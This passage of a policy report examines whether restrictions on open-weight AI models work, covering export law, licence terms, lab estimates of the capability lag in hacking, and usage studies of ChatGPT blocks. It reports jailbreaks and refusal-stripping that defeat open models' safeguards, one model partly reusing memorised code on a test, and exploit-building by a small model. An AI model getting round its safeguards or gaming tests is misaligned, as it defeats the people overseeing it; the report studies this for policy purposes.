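The Frankfurt cloud company is much easier to deal with. A court can order it to stop offering the model, fine it if it refuses, and demand its customer records. This matters most for the largest models. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Few people own such hardware, so many users depend on a host. If European hosts were banned from offering these models, some users would switch to hosts abroad. Large American cloud companies have European subsidiaries and would probably obey the ban. A small foreign host without such ties to Europe would be as hard to punish as Clearview.

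### Businesses and private users

The Lyon recruitment firm must comply with the AI Act even though the model is foreign and openly licensed. The Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk, so the open-source exemption for systems doesn't apply. If the product also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, Article 5 would forbid it. A French regulator can enforce both rules without the Hangzhou company's cooperation, and the firm's corporate customers may want proof of compliance before they buy.

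The police could search the Milan student's flat if they had grounds, but nobody receives a record of what she does with the model. The AI Act doesn't cover her, because it exempts individuals who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A government that wants to punish private misuse has to rely on criminal law, as the United Kingdom does with intimate images. Police can usually enforce such a law only after someone has found the result, for instance when a victim recognises herself in a picture.

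### Meta's licence for Europeans

Meta has tried to keep some of its models out of Europe by contract. The terms for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, released in 2024, grant no rights to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. Llama 4, released in 2025, has the same restriction. Europeans may still use products that others have built with these models, so a company in Boston can build an app on Llama 4 and sell it in Paris, even though a Parisian competitor has no licence to build one.

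The controls on downloading are much weaker than the licence. Meta's official pages on Hugging Face make users log in, give their details and accept the terms, and Hugging Face can refuse requests that appear to come from the EU. But users can give false details or hide their location with a virtual private network. They can also avoid the form by downloading a copy that someone else has uploaded. The licence mainly stops companies that have lawyers and fear a lawsuit from Meta.

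Meta has limited reason to sue a European hobbyist, because the EU exclusion protects the company from regulation rather than Europeans from the model. The exclusion also shifts legal responsibility. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. It must then meet duties written for the organisation that trained the model, even though it has no access to the training data. This discourages established firms from ignoring Meta's terms and gives regulators someone in the EU to hold responsible.

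### American law on published weights

The United States has jurisdiction over many leading developers, but its main export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, exclude most published software and technology. These count as published once their owner makes them available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example on an open website. There are narrow exceptions for some encryption software and files for making guns. An American company might therefore need a licence to send a controlled file to one customer in Shanghai, but not to publish it for everyone in the world.

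In January 2025 the Biden administration kept this exclusion in its AI Diffusion Rule, the first American export control on model weights. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not those of open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the better model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

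Just Security, an American law and policy journal, partly attributes the rule's treatment of open models to the backlash against a vetoed California safety bill that had covered them. The exclusion for published material was also an obstacle, because the Commerce Department would have had to create a new exception to control open weights. It would then have had to defend that exception in court, where developers could argue that publishing weights is protected speech.

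Sanctions law is also limited by an exemption for "informational materials" such as books, films and recordings. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, does not let the president restrict the import or export of these materials, whatever their format. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A finished file of model weights resembles a recording in some ways and a machine in others, and no court appears to have decided whether the exemption covers it. The Treasury applies the exemption only to material that already exists in full, so fine-tuning a model to order for a sanctioned customer would probably fall outside it even if weights qualified.

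Congress can change both exclusions, subject to the Constitution. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that, according to Just Security, would ban imports of Chinese AI models, including open ones, as well as exports to China. Congress had already passed a law against TikTok that shows how such a ban might work. It set fines of up to $5,000 per American user for app stores and hosting companies that kept distributing the app while it was under Chinese control, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. TikTok depends on its servers and on regular updates, so cutting off its American suppliers would eventually have disabled it. A similar law against an open-weight model would stop new downloads from American hosts but would not disable existing copies.

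### China's draft export controls

China's proposal of October 2026 would apply to the Hangzhou company before the file left the country. It would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) both explain that a model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export. News accounts disagreed on whether these thresholds applied only to models trained on "important data", but both law firms list training on such data as a separate ground.

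Core technology includes the weights, intermediate versions saved during training, source code, and methods for training the model or running it faster. A developer could therefore need a licence to send abroad even part of what a foreign company would need to rebuild the developer's model.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, applies the draft to current models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The public-domain exemption would cover the published weights of V4-Pro and Kimi K3, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. More models will cross the threshold as developers train larger ones. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times.

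A developer whose model is covered only by the ranking condition could wait until ten better models exist and then export it without a licence. The rule would then only delay the export, perhaps by just a few months because the field moves so fast. The other two conditions don't expire by themselves, although the commerce ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue.

The exemption for technology already in the public domain doesn't settle whether a company may publish something new. The ministry offers automatic licences for new open-source releases, which it says will let developers publish almost as soon as they file the paperwork. Akin notes that this offer covers only technologies on the restricted list. Developers could not use an automatic licence to publish technologies on the prohibited list, which includes tools that write malicious code capable of attacking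 critical infrastructure and models trained on the state's most sensitive "core data". Shivam reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds it unclear what the fast procedure would mean in practice. Colville also warns that the new compliance requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies.

The draft controls would not cover online services. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreigner who uses a restricted model through an app or an API receives answers but no technology, so the developer would not need an export licence. Installing the same model on a foreign company's servers would require one, and installing it on the developer's own servers abroad could qualify for an automatic licence. The American order against Anthropic's models in June, by contrast,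 cut foreigners off from the service itself. Under the Chinese draft, a developer that kept its weights in China could still serve foreign hackers, although it could also monitor their accounts and close them.

The duty to register exports of the listed technologies is already in force, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing a model's weights to foreigners as an example of such an export. ChinaTalk says no earlier revision of the catalogue came with an interim registration system, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, citing a state broadcaster, reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing. That is the government's version of events, but it suggests that registration was not yet holding back open releases.

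The consultation closed on 15 November. A few days later, an opinion piece in the state newspaper Global Times, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, defended the proposal without mentioning a final catalogue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes a draft, though the text may have been written during the consultation. No final version was publicly known in early December, so the licensing rules remained a proposal, while the duty to register continued to apply.

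### Control by the publishing country

If China refused to let the Hangzhou company publish, officials would have to deal with only one company, and neither the volunteer nor the student would have a file to copy. That would protect people everywhere from whatever harm the model might have done. A European ban takes effect after publication, so regulators have to deal with hosts, businesses and users one by one. The ban can reduce local use, but an attacker in a third country would still have the model.

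The publishing country can also put more pressure on the company, because the founders and engineers usually live there and the state can block the company's investments or sale. Manus, a start-up that built an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. According to 荣, Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks of the sale's announcement and in April 2026 ordered the parties to cancel it. Manus announced in August that the deal was off. China could still stop the sale after the company had moved abroad, whereas European authorities have struggled to make Clearview pay a single fine.

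This power is greatest before release. Once the Hangzhou company's weights are public, Chinese officials are no better able to recall copies held abroad than Italian officials are. China also can't stop a developer in another country from publishing a model that does the same things.

A country that fears the next Chinese release has no say in whether Beijing allows it. Webster thinks the Chinese government could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights, and infers that it did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models win Chinese companies users and goodwill abroad, and they undercut expensive American services. Beijing also has less to fear from misuse at home, where it can already monitor what people do online. Webster thinks a growing cyber threat to China's own interests could change Beijing's mind. Attacks that harmed only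 other countries would give it less reason to act.

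## Laboratory tests: how far open-weight models trail, and whether their safeguards hold

Restricting closed models delays the spread of an ability only until an open-weight model matches them. If nothing else changes, the delay can last no longer than this capability lag, and a government that takes a month to act shortens the delay by a month.

### How testers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure how far an open-weight model trails is to give it and older closed models the same tasks, find the closed model with the most similar score, and count the months between the two release dates. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking ability in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen suit someone with a technical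 job but little security training, and eight call for at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

AISI also tested the models' ability to attack simulated company networks. One network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than a well-run company's network.

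The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, borrows a statistical method from school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability θ_*i* and each task *j* a difficulty δ_*j*, and assumes that the chance of the model solving the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^-(θ_*i* - δ_*j*)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, using the results of 35 models. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it, and every 400 extra points multiply its odds of success by ten. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI scored it at 800 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about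 as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4 Pro came out.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines benchmark results into a general index and a hacking index. It measures how far open models trail closed ones by finding when the best closed model had the score that the best open model has now. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the hacking index to compare GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models.

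### The estimates for 2026

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, came out in June and is the subject of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Tester and measure | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
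| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Barry, Epoch's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | not one model | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | best open models of 2026 | not one model | about 4 months |

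AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so on its own tests the lag has shortened to 4 to 7 months. A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. If closed models improve faster than before, they can gain more in five months than they used to gain in eight.

UK AISI and CAISI also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to be published in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* does not give the lag in months. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 attack steps in The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

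Kimi K3 did worse on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved this for about 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. Open models had therefore caught up more on the early stages of an attack than on the most damaging stage.

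GLM-5.3 changed that within weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI, in an assessment published on 17 September, rated the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The post gives the view of Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and favours restrictions on such models. Anthropic's own tests compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a closed model it announced in April and shared only with selected defenders. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). On that measure, the lag was about four months. Anthropic had expected many other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models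 are coming*.

Independent measurements may become scarcer. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. In August, Congress began asking about missing reports, so the GLM-5.3 assessment in September was either an exception or one of the last.

### Why the estimates disagree

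Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails closed models vary with the test. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, CAISI found V4 Pro level with models two months older. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that DeepSeek itself estimated a longer lag of 3 to 6 months. AISI's short tasks gave a lag of 5 months, and CAISI's full set of tests gave 8. On AISI's simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than a closed model released 7 months earlier, which was not among the best at hacking even at the time.

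Random error explains little of this. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points either way. American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month, so 28 points is about half a month of progress. Using the benchmarks CAISI chose instead of those DeepSeek chose adds six months to the estimated lag.

Part of the reason is that the questions and answers in public benchmarks are on the internet, so developers can train on them, deliberately or not. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The security company Irregular found a similar problem when it hid flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight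 AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model partly relied on remembered code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so it's unclear whether memorization makes the lag look shorter or longer than it is.

The lag also varies between tasks within one field. Semgrep, another security company, tested models on a common fault that lets website users see other people's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that balances missed flaws against false alarms, and the best Claude model scored 37%, which would mean no lag. But Semgrep's technical chief told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building working attacks. In software engineering, KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that one independent ranking placed GLM-5.3 second only to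 Anthropic's Fable 5, which is about two months older.

The testers also differ in which groups of models they compare. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, while AISI and Epoch compare closed models with open ones. These comparisons are nearly the same as long as the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. They will no longer match if Chinese companies keep their best models private, as Alibaba has begun to do.

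The hacking tests are the relevant ones for a law aimed at hacking, and in them open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4 to 7 months. AISI thinks its setup slightly understates what open models can do, because it didn't tune its software for each one. It also warns against applying its figures to other abilities. None of these tests covers making realistic images, so they provide no estimate of how long a restriction on closed image generators would delay sexual deepfakes.

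### From Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2 in 131 days

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. CAISI gives GLM-5.2's release date as 16 June, and SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* confirms that Z.ai created the Hugging Face page for its weights that day. CAISI judged the two models similar at hacking, so GLM-5.2 trailed by 131 days at this level of ability.

If the American government had ordered that Opus 4.6 be kept from the public from the first day, the order would also have had to cover OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which AISI ranks alongside it. The order could have gained at most 131 days, or 71 if officials had needed 60 days to test the models and draft it.

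The exact number is more precise than the tests allow. CAISI calls the two models similar overall, but on one of its hacking benchmarks GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the challenges and Opus 4.6 solved 46%. If GLM-5.2 was still a little weaker, open models matched Opus 4.6 later, perhaps with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only equalled Opus 4.5, and by that measure the open models took nearly seven months to catch up.

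There is also less to gain during those 131 days than afterwards. Anthropic could already filter requests to Opus 4.6 and close the accounts of people who misused it, so the restriction would have prevented only the misuse that got past these controls. By contrast, anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could use it with no controls. Most of the benefit therefore depends on how well defenders use the adaptation buffer.

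### Do the followers depend on the leader?

The 131-day estimate is based on the assumption, which may be wrong, that Z.ai would have published on the same date whatever happened to Opus 4.6. If Z.ai trains its models partly on the outputs of American ones, withdrawing the American models also removes some of its training material. Suppose a closed model appears in January and an open one would normally match it in June. If losing that material delays the open model until September, the restriction provides eight months of delay instead of five.

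Researchers at the security company Graphistry have suggested that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but this is unproven. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The Manhattan Institute gives fear of distillation as one reason American developers don't publish even their outdated models.

Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a test of whether withholding a model slows followers. Only selected defenders could use it, so Z.ai had no easy way to collect its outputs, yet GLM-5.3 came close to it on ExploitBench about four months later. This suggests that withholding a single model doesn't delay followers for long. However, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public from April, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Z.ai could have collected GPT-5.5's outputs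 instead. A restriction that covered every leading American model might have delayed GLM-5.3 more, but nobody has tried one.

Z.ai's account of how it improved the model fits either explanation. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks for building attacks. According to its model page, *GLM-5.3*, both versions have the same base model, and all the gains come from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a finished base model to follow instructions and complete tasks. Distillation usually happens at that stage, but so does the practice on programming tasks that Z.ai credits for the gains.

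If distillation matters a lot, the number of months by which open models trail is a poor measure of whether a restriction works. A restriction that stopped all progress at the frontier would let open models catch up, reducing the lag to zero, but it would still serve its purpose by delaying the next dangerous ability. Governments should therefore also track when an ability becomes freely available.

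### What it costs to run a large model

Someone who can download an open-weight model may not have the hardware to run it. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 1,600 gigabytes at one byte each. Holding them takes at least 12 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, which each have 141 gigabytes of memory and cost tens of thousands of dollars. A good graphics card for a home computer has 24 or 32 gigabytes. Compression can halve or quarter the size of the file, usually with some loss of quality, but V4 Pro would still be far too large for a laptop. Data-centre chips can also be rented, as CAISI did to run GLM-5.2.

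Renting the model by the request is much cheaper. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on its simulated networks costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Most users of large open models therefore have good reason to use a hosting service, which a government can regulate. Users who want to hide their requests from hosts have to run the model themselves on hardware they buy or rent, which well-funded criminals and intelligence agencies can afford. A ban on hosting would mainly affect people with little money and little determination, so it would be more useful against harm from local use than against professional attackers abroad.

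Smaller models weaken even this barrier. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of its model. Kumari reports that Anthropic gave Flash public information about two known Chrome flaws, and it combined them into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The attack presumably wouldn't work on an updated copy of Chrome, but many people install updates late.

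### Refusals in published models

Some proposals would allow publication if the developer made the model safe first. Most developers rely on training the model to refuse harmful requests. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But when CAISI gave it ten technical tasks in building attacks without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

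Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the institutes' attack tasks. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of Irregular's 13 hacking scenarios, and it completed three. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of attempts. None of those techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, though CAISI and Irregular also found weak safeguards in Z.ai's models.

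All these tests used models with their refusals intact, but anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the refusals. Anthropic made a copy of GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals, and according to Kumari the copy still performed most of its normal tasks. A law requiring stronger refusals could help with hosted services and casual users, but it would do little about anyone willing to alter the weights or download an altered copy.

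Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated removal attempts during training so that the model would learn to withstand them. Their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) re-examined this defence and another, and found that modest changes to the attack often defeated them. A defence that survives its developers' own tests may therefore still fail against attacks they did not try.

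### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the model's training data from the start. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by researchers at AISI, the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and other institutions. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on an ordinary collection of text and others on a filtered version of it. To filter the text, they first used a list of technical terms to find documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. In some versions, a second program then assessed those documents more closely. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

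The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than unfiltered ones and did about as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier defences, which developers add after training, had failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

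Filtering has a clear weakness, because the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it into the question. A model connected to a search engine might find what its training left out. An attacker who already has the right documents could also fine-tune for longer than the researchers did, although collecting 300 million tokens of specialist text takes some skill. The models were tiny by the standards of 2026. A model more than 200 times larger may be able to use the ordinary science that remains to work out some of what the filter removed.

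Hacking knowledge looks harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology. Few ordinary users need a detailed account of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but the knowledge that helps a model attack software is largely the knowledge it needs to write and repair software. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training, and calls the ability emergent. If that is accurate, removing hacking manuals from the training data would not have prevented it. A developer might have to make a model worse at programming to make it safer, and programming is a large part of what customers want.

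### OpenAI's worst-case tests

A developer can also test how dangerous a model becomes in the hands of malicious users before publishing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before its August 2025 release of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI had already filtered some dangerous biological material from the models' training data.

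OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers and tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security challenges. They compared the altered versions with other companies' open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields.

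The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields. It was slightly better than existing open models on some biology tests, but the researchers concluded that it didn't substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results.

This is a better test than checking whether the unmodified model refuses, because it assumes that users will remove the refusals. But it only estimates what attackers can do with the methods and computing power that OpenAI used in 2025, and the weights remain available as methods improve. The change from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests how much a model can improve without a new base model. In about two months, Z.ai more than doubled the model's results at building attacks. Few outsiders have Z.ai's money or staff, but a test of GLM-5.2 in June would have had to account for that improvement to measure the true worst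 case.

Comparing a new model with existing ones also has the weakness of marginal-risk judgements noted earlier. A developer in 2026 can argue that a model about as capable as GLM-5.3 adds little risk, even if GLM-5.3 itself would have failed the test.

Nvidia, with Microsoft and other partners, launched a set of shared tools called Model Risk Bench on 1 December 2026. It combines tests, common definitions of risk, and extra post-training to correct the weaknesses that the tests find, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Regulators in different countries could use the tests as a common standard. The corrections are less reassuring for open-weight models, because safeguards added in post-training are the easiest for users to remove.

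Filtering and worst-case testing are voluntary, and a developer that uses them has to do so before publishing the model. The developer's home country could make both a condition of release.

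## Usage studies: what happens when a country blocks a digital service

Laboratory tests measure what a model can do for someone who has it, but a ban's effect also depends on how many people stop using the model. Researchers have studied several online services that a company or government blocked in some places but not others. Most people in these studies wanted the service for harmless reasons, so the results apply more easily to office workers than to criminals.

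### ChatGPT in countries without access

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, new users needed an internet address and a phone number from a country on the company's approved list, which excluded China, Russia and Iran. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) estimated how many scientists in countries off the list used ChatGPT anyway, by looking for traces of its style in their papers.

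Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT's launch and used ChatGPT to polish them. They then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. It uses four standard statistical methods to estimate the chance that ChatGPT edited an abstract, and flags the abstract if the average estimate is above 50%. In tests it was right about 97% of the time for biology and medicine, and 94% for computing, physics and related fields.

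Bao and colleagues applied the classifier to preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal has accepted them. They used about 234,000 from the biology and medicine sites bioRxiv and medRxiv and a sample of 106,000 from arXiv, which covers mainly computing, mathematics and physics. By August 2023 the classifier flagged 12.6% of new preprints overall, 22.3% of those from China and 11.1% of those from countries with legal access.

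The paper's abstract describes use in restricted countries as "7.7% higher". This must mean percentage points, because a relative increase of 7.7% would only raise 11.1% to 12%. The figure also fits only biology and medicine. The table shows the difference in estimated use between papers whose authors all worked in restricted countries and other papers, adjusted for subject and month.

| Preprints compared | To 5 February 2023 | To March 2024 |
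|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | 0.0 points | +7.9 points |
| arXiv | -2.1 points | +2.2 points |
| Asian countries only, all three sites | -0.7 points | +2.2 points |

The first column covers the ten weeks when ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot, so any AI writing almost certainly came from it. None of the differences in that column is statistically significant. When the researchers classed papers by the country of the first or last author alone, arXiv papers from restricted countries showed significantly less use, by 2.5 to 2.9 points. Most of that gap is probably classifier error, since the classifier had already flagged 1.7 points fewer of their papers before ChatGPT existed. The early weeks are also a weak test because there was little AI writing for a restriction to reduce. The classifier flagged roughly 3% of biology and medicine preprints, hardly more than the 2% it had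 flagged by mistake before the launch.

The second column is more precise but harder to interpret, because it includes the seven months after 31 August 2023, when the Chinese company Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public. China's lead was already visible by then, so Ernie Bot can't be the only cause.

Chinese scientists may also have wanted ChatGPT more than scientists elsewhere, because journals expect papers in English. If so, their use could have been even higher without the restrictions. To check this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found more use where OpenAI had blocked access. This only partly solves the problem, since Chinese and South Korean scientists may differ in many ways besides their English. A better test would follow a single country as its access changed. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to Saudi Arabia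 in August 2023 and to Egypt and Vietnam that November, but nearly all the preprints from restricted countries come from China, Russia and Iran, which remained restricted throughout.

Vocabulary is also an indirect measure of use. The researchers trained the classifier using six prompts they wrote themselves, but scientists in different countries may ask ChatGPT for different things. If scientists with legal access mostly use it for programming or finding ideas, a study of abstracts will undercount them. A flagged abstract also doesn't show who used ChatGPT, since an editing company abroad could have done so. Liang et al. (2025) used a different method, based on shifts in word frequency, and estimated that AI had modified up to 22% of computer science papers, which supports the finding that use grew quickly.

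The study is good evidence that ChatGPT was in common use among Chinese scientists despite the restrictions, but weaker evidence that the restrictions had no effect. Bao and colleagues point to a market in workarounds that developed soon after the launch. People in restricted countries could buy approved accounts or foreign phone numbers, or send their questions through an intermediary's server.

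### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy allows a comparison of usage before, during and after a block on ChatGPT. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, blocked the service from 1 April 2023, nearly two years before its order against DeepSeek, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. It lifted the block on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

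Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied about 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, which records every change to a public project. They compared the change in Italians' activity after the block with the change in the other two countries over the same days. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of software on a given day fell by about half for two working days, down 1.2 percentage points from the usual 2.4%. Other measures of their output did not change significantly, and programmers without an affiliation showed no effect.

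Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that Italians lost time looking for ways around the block and then found them. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of Tor, a free network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9% through hard-to-detect entry points but did not rise through ordinary ones.

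A year later Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. It covers more than 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison and uses broader measures of output. It found that the block had no significant effect on overall output, although Italians closed fewer "issues", the reports of faults and requests that programmers work through. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing these programmers down. They call the evidence of circumvention tentative and note that many employers prohibit VPNs on their networks.

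The original 50% fall is therefore a poor basis for claims about the harm a ban does. Both versions measure programmers' output, so neither shows how many Italians stopped using ChatGPT. Many of the programmers may not have needed it, since GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available.

Circumvention makes the effect of a block harder to measure. If half of Italy's programmers got around it, comparing all Italian programmers with all Austrian ones would show only half the effect on those who lost access. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian block, gives this warning about its own estimates. It found that searches for VPNs returned to their earlier level once the block ended, which suggests that people had wanted them for ChatGPT.

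The block had a clearer effect on financial analysts. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the block. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. An earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened, a sign that investors had less information. Although analysts could have bought a VPN as easily as programmers, banks watch their employees' computers closely, and analysts have little reason to risk their jobs to write reports faster.

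### Chinese students with free access

People may also ignore a workaround because they don't much want what it gives them. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. The experiment involved 1,800 students, according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*.

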